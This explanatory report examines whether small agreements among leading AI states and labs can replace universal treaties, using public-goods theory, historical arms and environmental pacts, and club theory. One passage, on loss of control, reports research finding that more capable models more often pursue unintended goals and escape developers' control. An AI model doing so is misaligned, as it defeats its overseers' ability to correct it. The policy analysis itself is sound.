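# AI Safety Agreements Among a Few Leading States and Labs

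## What a minilateral agreement is and when a few parties can protect everyone

A minilateral agreement is an agreement among the smallest group of parties able to make a real difference to a problem. In AI safety, the prevention of accidents, misuse and other serious harm from artificial intelligence, those parties are the few states and companies that build the most capable systems. The usual alternative is a universal treaty, a binding agreement that is open to any state and meant to include nearly all of them. Such a treaty usually takes years to negotiate, and a large state can weaken it by staying out. A minilateral agreement may be quicker to reach, but it leaves out most of the world, so its value depends on how much of the danger comes from outside the group.

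### Kinds of agreement

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it in 2009. Naím complained about worldwide talks that missed their deadlines and ended in broken financial promises. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem.

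A bilateral agreement, between two parties, is the smallest case. Multilateral agreements are harder to define. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, which is coordination among three or more states under general principles that set out proper conduct for a class of actions. A pact of five states could meet that definition and still be minilateral. In practice, multilateral bodies tend to include everyone, while the founders of a minilateral group choose members for their importance to the problem. Usage varies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) applies "minilateral" to partnerships among middle powers, which leaves out the United States and China.

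Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a small forum and a universal one, held within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. The G7 group of rich democracies seated AI executives at the leaders' table in Évian, and the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China does not belong to the G7, so that forum was small but not minilateral in Naím's sense.

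Agreements also differ in legal force. A binding treaty creates duties under international law, which also limits how a party may leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the rules from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state normally may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A political statement, such as a summit declaration, creates no such duties, so a government can drop it without breaking the law. Natorski describes the AI commitments that states negotiate in multilateral bodies as soft law, meaning that they are non-binding. Companies cannot join a treaty between states, but they can sign contracts with one another or make public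 promises.

A legally binding treaty is not automatically enforced. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that no world government can compel a state to join a treaty or keep it, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others do. A political statement between the right parties can therefore be worth more than a treaty without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state and only later includes other countries.

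### The leading states and labs in late 2026

Those two states are well ahead of the rest. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that developing countries largely lack advanced AI of their own and depend on technology from one or the other. The leading American labs, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's AI company competes with them. China's strongest developers include Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. A pact among the leaders would therefore involve two governments, or three to seven companies.

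### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from using. In Barrett's example, one person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's. Global public goods, such as a stable climate or the absence of smallpox, have both properties among countries.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. If a lab prevents a worldwide disaster, countries that contributed nothing are as safe as the country that did, but the lab bears the costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly describes how a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors while society at large benefits. Each party is therefore tempted to free-ride, enjoying the shared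 benefit while leaving others to provide it. The harm from a disaster would also be shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the catastrophe from a misaligned system, one whose goals depart from what people want, as falling on the winner and the losers of an AI race alike.

Not every ingredient of safety is public in this sense. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a government may keep a safety technique secret because it also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues also raise the political worry that calling safety a global good suggests everybody is responsible for it, which may dilute the responsibility of the few developers and states whose conduct matters most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions are often better placed than single companies or countries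 to deal with AI risks. How large the coalition has to be depends on how the separate efforts combine.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists call the rule that combines the parties' efforts an aggregation technology. They traditionally assumed that efforts add up, until *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considered two other rules alongside addition. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of n parties and X the amount of the good that everybody receives.

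- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Barrett gives international examples. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they happen. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, since one country that fails to eliminate it undoes the work of all the others. The polio vaccines were a best shot, since researchers in the United States developed them with American private money and the whole world uses them. Some cases are mixed, and Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, covers them by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is one, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest link.

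Free-riding does the least damage under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, a party that cuts its effort below everyone else's lowers the total to its own level and immediately suffers the loss, whereas under best shot each party can wait for another to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong experimental support for these predictions. But under the weakest-link rule, no party contributes more than it would want for itself, no matter how much the others give, so supply stops at the level that suits the least willing party.

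Money can raise that limit. Barrett reports that the campaign against smallpox received about $98 million in international assistance, while the United States alone gained an estimated $150 million a year from eradication. A few rich states could have paid the full cost and still benefited. But they could not have eliminated the disease in other countries without those countries' cooperation.

Best-shot goods suit small groups much better. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) describes them as goods that states can supply "unilaterally or minilaterally". When the good is all-or-nothing, a country will probably supply it, perhaps alone, if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. If no single country's benefit covers the cost but several countries' combined benefits do, those countries have to pool their contributions.

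Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, make safety efforts of 8, 6 and 1 on a common scale. The total is 15, the weakest link is 1 and the best shot is 8. If A and B sign a pact and each raise their effort to 10 while C stays at 1, the total rises to 21 and the best shot to 10. The weakest link is still 1, so the pact adds no protection if everyone's safety depends on the lowest effort.

### Leader-determined risk

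None of these formulas accounts for how powerful each developer's system is. Leader-determined risk is risk to everyone that depends mainly on how careful the most advanced developer is. In the purest case, the world's safety equals the effort of the most capable developer. Swapping the efforts of A and C shows how this rule differs from best shot. After the swap, the most capable developer's effort is 1 and the least capable developer's is 8, so best shot stays at 8 but leader-determined safety falls to 1.

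Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the idea a mathematical form for two firms. The frontier, the highest capability reached by anyone, is the maximum of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold marks the level that current safety research and institutions can handle, and D is the distance of the frontier above it. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, is

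λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0,

where λ₀ is a possible jump at the threshold and φ(D) is a function that never falls as D grows. The follower's capability appears nowhere in the formula. Care here means restraint: the leader keeps everyone safe by staying at or below the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-seeking firms in mind but think that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

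Estimates of disaster risk depend a good deal on the assumption that only the leading developer matters. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) contains formulas for two cases. Let sᵢ be the odds that developer i avoids causing a disaster, so that its probability of avoiding one is sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ). If every developer can cause a disaster independently, the probability that none does is the product of these probabilities. If only the winner of the race can cause one, the probability of avoiding it is their average, weighted by each developer's probability of winning.

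Treated as odds, the efforts of 8, 6 and 1 give developers A, B and C probabilities of 8/9, 6/7 and 1/2 of avoiding a disaster. The product of these probabilities is about 0.38. If the developers' chances of winning are 50, 40 and 10 percent, the weighted average is about 0.84. If a pact makes A and B perfectly safe, the product rises only to 0.50, because C still has an even chance of causing a disaster. The weighted average rises to 0.95, which leaves a risk of 5 percent instead of 50. But if the extra care slows A and B so much that C's chance of winning grows to 40 percent, the weighted average falls to 0.80, which is worse than the 0.84 without a pact.

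Which of the two cases applies depends on how capable a system must be to cause the disaster. Suppose A, B and C have capabilities of 10, 9 and 6, and only systems above 8 can cause it. C's carelessness then adds no danger. Safety depends on the lowest effort among the parties with dangerous systems, which is B's effort of 6, and the pact raises that to 10. If systems above 5 are dangerous, C's effort of 1 counts again and the pact fails.

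| Rule | Before the pact | After A and B raise their efforts to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | 21 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 |
| Best shot | 8 | 10 |
| Weakest link among systems above 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Weakest link among systems above 5 | 1 | 1 |

Outside a worked example, nobody can measure the threshold directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has even measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

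### Three conditions for replacing a universal treaty

The first condition, which follows from the example, is that the members must hold every system able to cause the harm. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO states and China, and assumes that some states outside it keep "much less but non-negligible" capability. Such an agreement covers the whole danger only if causing the harm takes more capability than those outsiders can build. Otherwise, the members bear its burdens without getting the protection it was meant to provide.

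This must also stay true until safety research has caught up or the outsiders have joined. If C gains one point of capability a year, it reaches 8 after two years and becomes dangerous soon after, even if A and B keep their agreement. Safety research can help by raising the threshold. An outsider's progress could also give members a legal ground to leave. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have.

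Finally, the members must be able to enforce the agreement. They need verification, which means checking that each party is keeping its word, and a response to cheating. Barrett, writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, argues that the threatened punishment must be severe enough to deter cheating and credible, meaning that the punisher is better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a lake can meet both conditions, because if one resumes polluting, the other gains by resuming too, and both know this in advance. In a large group, those who retaliate by cutting their own contributions may mostly hurt themselves. Finke is pessimistic about enforcing AI agreements, arguing that unless states can switch off each other's AI hardware, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

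The first and third conditions are in tension. Each state or lab that joins brings more of the dangerous systems under the agreement, but also makes it harder for the members to police themselves.

### Which harms fit which rule

Loss of control over an AI system comes closest to being a leader-determined risk. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the chance that a model pursues unintended goals rises with its capability, and so does its ability to get out of its developers' control. The paper divides this danger into step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Only developers advancing the frontier create it, so a pact among the leaders can cover it. State hazard accumulates for as long as models of a given capability exist. Followers who reach that capability add to it, which moves the risk closer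 to a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues start from the weakest-link view, arguing that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. The disagreement is partly about timing, since both descriptions can be true of the same technology a few years apart.

In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Grace (2016) classes a technical solution for controlling a very powerful AI system as a best-shot good, because one country's solution could serve everyone. Each developer still has to use the solution, though, and a careless one may not.

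Misuse of widely available models is a weakest-link problem. An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run or change it, and its developer cannot recall the copies. One release can equip criminals in every country. Barrett treats defense against bioterrorism the same way, since a pathogen released in one place threatens all the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the odds of a catastrophic error rise with the number of actors who could make one. A pact of leading labs can restrict the members' own models, but its protection ends when an outsider publishes a model capable of the same harm.

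Military escalation belongs to a further category in *Why Cooperate?*, which Barrett calls mutual restraint and Grace reproduces. Countries provide this kind of good by not doing something, and the standard example is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. In the terms used above, avoiding escalation is a weakest-link good among the armed states only, because peace depends on the least restrained of them. When two rivals hold most of the relevant weapons, a bilateral agreement between them can supply much of the good, and other countries benefit without signing. But Barrett also classes nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint, and in that case the states that have to hold back include all those that could build a bomb and have not.

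## Agreements among a few leading powers before AI, 1922 to 2015

Small groups of leading powers made agreements on warships, nuclear weapons and pollution long before AI. Five of the best known date from 1922 to 2015. Outsiders had little effect on some of these agreements but badly weakened others.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), covers capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that weigh more than 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. It limits their total tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy,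 a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

The treaty also named the ships each country could keep, at first 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. Those three countries had to scrap or disarm nearly all their other capital ships, including unfinished ones. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

Japan had its own reasons to accept the smaller share. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan, Britain and the United States also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

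The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement ship, laid its keel and completed it, and give the ship's weight, length, width and depth in the water. Engineers can estimate a ship's weight from the other three measurements, and a battleship takes years to build, so a large one would have been hard to hide. Smaller violations were easier to hide. Finke notes that several parties broke the treaty, some only in spirit and some outright.

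Outsiders mattered little, since no other country had a fleet comparable to those of the treaty's five members. The five still promised not to sell or give warships to foreign navies, and any warship their shipyards built for a non-member had to respect the treaty's limits on size and guns.

The treaty's greater weakness was that it capped the size of cruisers at 10,000 tons but not their number, so the navies could keep competing by building smaller ships. In 1930 the five powers met again in London and extended the pause in battleship building through 1936, in a treaty reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

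Any member could, by giving two years' notice, end the Washington treaty for all members at the end of 1936 at the earliest. Japan, which by then wanted equality with the two largest navies, gave notice in December 1934. A successor treaty of 1936 (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) reduced the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, but only if all the Washington powers accepted the change by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit returned to 16 inches.

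One of the treaty's own members, Japan, ended it. The fixed ratio had made the deal possible in 1922, but it also locked in that year's ranking of naval powers, and Japan eventually stopped accepting third place.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

By the mid-1950s, open-air nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes a 1954 American test that exploded with almost twice the expected force and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries then testing, spent eight years negotiating a ban.

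In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their nuclear tests while they negotiated a treaty, with no system for checking one another. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to test as well. It resumed testing on September 1, although France had not tested since the warning. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, point to pressure from the Soviet military and note that the pause collapsed during a crisis over Berlin. The French tests therefore look more like an excuse than a cause. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, by the count of Kimball and Boese (2003) in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

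Underground testing was the main obstacle to a full ban. Instruments in other countries can detect the debris, sound and electromagnetic pulse from a bomb that explodes in the air. If the bomb explodes underground, the rock traps most of the debris, and distant instruments record a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts would be enough to pick up explosions as small as one kiloton in the air. Underground, the same posts would catch nine out of ten tests of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

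In the early 1960s, American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors. They eventually came down to seven. The Soviet Union never offered more than three, and at times refused any. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. New measurements also hardened the American position by suggesting that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. Burr and Montford say that finding turned out to be wrong.

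In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a ban he had previously rejected, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that each side believed its own detection systems could monitor those three places, so neither had to admit inspectors. That made the partial ban possible, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the text in ten days. Underground, too, the treaty prohibits only what the parties could detect from afar, which meant explosions that put radioactive debris outside the testing country's borders.

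Most countries later joined, but France and China did not. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout still dropped a great deal, because the total is the sum of what each country produces and the two superpowers had produced most of it.

The treaty did much less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy hoped the treaty would isolate China and pressure it to give up its bomb program. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had his negotiator sound out the Soviets about joint action against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

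The treaty also did not slow the arms race between its members. Kennedy had won the support of American military chiefs by promising them an aggressive program of underground tests. Kimball and Boese argue that by ending the most visible explosions, the treaty also reduced public pressure for a full ban. Negotiators did not complete one until 1996, and it has never entered into force. The three founders had kept a veto over amendments to the 1963 treaty. When six other countries proposed extending it to underground tests, the United States made clear at a 1991 conference that it would block the change.

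### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The treaty required safeguards on exported materials and equipment but had no arrangements to discourage exporters from selling sensitive technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

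Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. In 1975, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. American officials considered France essential because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. The French feared that the group would look like a cartel, but joined after Kissinger promised that it would decide by consensus.

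That promise limited what the group could agree on. Several members wanted to export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France refused, so the first guidelines required safeguards only on the items members sold. They listed the nuclear items covered and asked buyers to promise not to use them for explosions. The guidelines were not legally binding. According to the group's official history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), each government applies the guidelines through its own export licenses, and the group takes no collective decisions on them.

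By the time the guidelines became public in 1978, the group had grown to 15 governments and stopped meeting. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show how the 14-year gap in meetings hampered efforts to control exports to Pakistan, which was buying ordinary industrial parts that the guidelines did not cover. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. Many machines use them, but some run at the high frequencies that uranium centrifuges need. Because the group was not meeting, Britain had to approach other producing countries one at a time. Pakistan had functioning centrifuges by 1978.

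The group met again in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. In 1992 it adopted full-scope safeguards and a separate list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, having already dropped its objection. The members also agreed to notify one another when they refused a dual-use export. Before selling the same item, other members would consult the country that had refused, which made it harder for one supplier to profit from a sale another had turned down.

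The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The smaller group was able to include France, which the treaty could not do at the time, and to cover technology the treaty had left out. But it should not be counted as a replacement for the treaty, because its rules depend on the treaty's legal promises and on the IAEA's inspectors.

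Neither arrangement stopped India and Pakistan, which stayed outside both, from testing nuclear bombs in 1998. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) describes how members weakened their own rules. Russia supplied reactor fuel to India after 1992, and China kept building power plants in Pakistan, arguing that the contracts predated the new rules. In 2008 the group exempted India under American pressure. Both countries applied to join in 2016, but members have never reached consensus on either. Consensus, which had brought France in, was much harder to reach with 48 members than with seven.

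### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to study the problem but left binding limits for later. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version required members to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. To check progress, members report their production, imports and exports every year.

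The protocol could enter into force once eleven parties accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The large users could therefore begin without waiting for every other country, and no country risked cutting back almost alone.

Article 4 banned members from importing the gases from non-members and provided for similar bans on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could continue making CFCs, but it would lose part of its export market, and the remaining market shrank with each country that joined. Non-members that could show they were meeting the same limits were exempt.

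The protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund through which richer countries paid poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Finke counts 197 ratifying states and finds that none has withdrawn. It is hard to say how much of this success the trade limits explain, because chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time, which made joining cheaper.

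### The United States–China climate announcement

In Beijing on November 12, 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' climate targets. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about a fifth of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. The announcement was not a treaty, set no penalties, and created no new system for checking whether the two countries met their targets.

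The United States and China together produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases. Cuts by these two countries would matter, but they could not solve the problem alone because other countries' emissions also added to the total. More than 180 countries submitted their own plans before the Paris Agreement was completed in December 2015.

Governments had already agreed in Warsaw in 2013 that each country would propose its own contribution, so the announcement's importance was political. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set no targets for developing countries, including China, and the United States never ratified it. Now that the two largest emitters had accepted limits together, neither could as easily cite the other as a reason to do nothing, though the Paris talks might have succeeded anyway.

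Broad membership has not guaranteed that countries do much. Finke reports that the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement as soon as its terms allowed, rejoined soon after, and used the exit clause again four years later. New national plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September.

### The results compared

| Agreement | Founders | Result |
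|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five naval powers | Collapsed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Three nuclear powers | Partly replaced a universal ban |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven exporters | Grew, and supplements a universal treaty |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries and the European Community | Became universal |
| United States–China announcement | Two emitters | Contributed to a nearly universal agreement |

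None of the five agreements fully replaced a universal treaty. The test ban came closest, but only for fallout, where the founders were the main source of the harm. The Washington treaty and the unwritten 1958 pause in nuclear testing both collapsed because a founder no longer wanted what it had agreed to, and neither agreement gave the other parties a way to make it stay.

The Montreal Protocol gained members because it penalized countries that stayed out and benefited those that joined. The climate announcement created no such incentives, and its success depended on a worldwide negotiation that was already under way. The economic theory of stable coalitions offers a more general explanation of why some groups grow and others fall apart.

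### How well the comparison with AI holds

Countries can count each other's warships and detect test explosions from outside, but training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, are harder to see. Still, the largest new data centers use around a gigawatt of power, and a building site of that size is difficult to hide from satellites. It is harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

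Training is therefore most like an underground test, because a rival can detect that something is there but cannot tell what it is. Governments would probably have to argue again about inspectors, and trade secrets would be another reason to refuse them. If governments instead followed the example of the 1963 test ban, they would limit only what they could observe from afar, such as the construction of very large data centers or the public release of models. A lab could then train a dangerous model in an existing data center and keep it private without breaking any rule.

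A battleship's weight was a reasonable guide to its power, but the computing power used in training is a poorer guide to what a model can do. Finke points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. The older agreements suggest that competition would shift to data and algorithms, as it shifted to cruisers after 1922 and to underground nuclear tests after 1963.

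States would also have much less time to respond to a withdrawal from an AI treaty. Two years' notice gave the naval powers time to respond because battleships took years to build. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and so proposes four months' notice for an AI treaty.

Trade limits may apply better to AI. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the countries that host them could deny chips to outsiders, much as the nuclear suppliers restrict reactors. But almost every buyer has an ordinary use for chips, which makes the problem seen with Pakistan's inverters much larger. People can also download open-weight models from abroad, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

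The governments that banned atmospheric nuclear tests were also responding to harm people had already suffered. Governments do not yet have comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe. Finke assumes that states negotiating an AI treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, an informal pause could break down like the nuclear testing pause that began in 1958 and lasted less than three years.

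## Why small groups cooperate: club theory from 1965 to 2015

Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied cooperation mostly by comparing what a party gives up to cooperate, what it gets in return, and what it would get by staying out, leaving diplomacy aside.

### Olson on small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that free-riding often keeps people with a common interest from acting on it. He expected small groups to do better because each member receives a larger share of the benefit, so one of them may gain enough to justify providing it alone, and because a few parties can bargain more easily than hundreds. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, draws on Olson to explain why relatively large states have stronger reasons to supply collective goods and to organize others to supply them. Large states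 also tend to contribute more than their share, since small ones expect to get the good anyway.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, offers a formula that shows how much size matters. Let θᵢ be country i's share of the world economy, and suppose that climate damage falls on countries in proportion to their size. A country that looks only after itself will set its carbon price, the charge for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, at θᵢ times the damage that a ton does to the whole world. As a fraction of the level that would be best for all countries together, the world's average effort is then

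H = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ².

H is 10 percent with ten equal countries and 50 percent with two. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus estimates H at about 12 percent.

Suppose two states each hold 40 percent of the stake and many very small states hold the rest. Acting separately, the states reach about 32 percent of the best level. If the two large states agree to act as one, the figure doubles to about 64 percent, even though the small states do almost nothing.

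Olson's claim about group size needs a qualification for public goods such as safety. A new member doesn't reduce the benefit to existing members and may contribute a little. A larger group can therefore end up with more of the good in total, while falling further short of the amount that would be best for the group.

### Buchanan on the best size of a club

The economist James Buchanan published "An Economic Theory of Clubs" in the same year as Olson's book. He considered goods that a group can share while excluding everyone else, such as a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member no longer outweighs the extra crowding.

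Suppose a pool costs $3,600 a year and each member adds $4 worth of crowding for everybody. With n members, each bears a cost of 3,600/n + 4n dollars. The best size is 30 members, where that cost is lowest at $240, compared with $260 for 20 members and $250 for 40. In Buchanan's full model, the members also decide how large a pool to build.

Protection from a worldwide AI disaster is a public good rather than a club good. A safety agreement becomes a club only if its members attach some other benefit that they can withhold from outsiders. Some of those benefits suffer from crowding. If members share details of security flaws, for example, every additional member is another place where the details can leak. So the best group for sharing secrets may be smaller than the group that has to act carefully.

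### The smallest group that gains

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) starts with hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The essay, which Schelling included in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, defines k as the smallest number of people who gain by cooperating even if nobody else joins them. They may resent the free riders, who gain more than they do, but they are still better off than if nobody had cooperated.

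Suppose that a state gives up 1 unit to contribute to a shared good, and each contribution yields 0.4 units to every state, including the contributor. A single contributor has a net loss of 0.6. With two contributors, each receives 0.8, a net loss of 0.2. With three, each receives 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, so k is three. A state that stays out while three others contribute also receives 1.2 but gives up nothing.

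In a 1985 article cited in Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), the political scientist Duncan Snidal applied this reasoning to world politics. He argued that a few large states could take over from a declining leader if together they gained enough, and that the result might even be better and fairer. He was responding to a time when many scholars believed that an open world economy needed one dominant power and worried about the decline of the United States. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that a group replacing a single leader needs an institution that shapes its members' behavior, as well as power and worldwide interests.

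Outsiders can destroy the gains from cooperation in some cases but not in others. In one of Schelling's examples, ship owners share the cost of a lighthouse. Once enough of them pay, they benefit no matter how many others use the light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, the rest will not gain from limiting their own catch, however strictly they do so. Published safety research is like the lighthouse, while slowing AI development is closer to limiting the whale catch.

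Schelling's harbor example shows that a few more outsiders can change the result. The harbor becomes too crowded when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to operate a third of the time, about 30 of their ships are in use at once, which leaves just enough room for the other ten to operate full time. With 120 owners, all of them have to join the agreement to avoid crowding.

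### Why the group stops growing

The group of three in the earlier example is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would lose 0.2 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left loses its gain. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it would get 0.6 as a member (1.6 − 1) but gets 1.2 by staying out. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proves that, in general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here the cost divided by the benefit is 2.5, so the stable size is three.

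A "small" group can be quite large under this rule. If the benefit is 0.11 instead of 0.4, ten states have to contribute before any of them gains. In a world of ten states, all ten will contribute, but each gains only 0.1. With a benefit of 0.4, each would gain 3 if all ten contributed, but only three do. Barrett concludes that treaties achieve the least when cooperation would bring the largest gains.

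His account of the Montreal Protocol fits this pattern. Banning the gases that destroy ozone was so cheap relative to the benefit that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even on its own. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, and its trade limits helped.

Barrett treats staying out of an agreement and cheating on it as separate problems, but shows that solving the first usually solves the second. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is act as if it had left, so a threat that deters leaving also deters cheating.

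The threat must also be credible. Barrett considers a strategy known as Grim, under which a single violation ends cooperation forever. Two countries would be foolish to follow it, since both would gain by cooperating again. Another strategy, Getting-Even, is more credible. The wronged country withholds cooperation until the cheater has cooperated alone for as long as it cheated, and then both resume. This strategy can always sustain full cooperation between two countries, but not always among three.

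This result assumes that each country can see what the other is doing, and that no single violation permanently changes the contest. Both assumptions may fail for AI, because a lab can hide its training from a rival and might gain a lead the rival cannot close.

### Why the largest stable coalition is three

In the examples so far, a state either contributes or does not. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies agreements whose members also choose how much to contribute. In the simplest version, each of N identical states contributes an amount q at a cost of cq²/2 and receives a benefit of bQ, where Q is the total contribution and b and c are constants.

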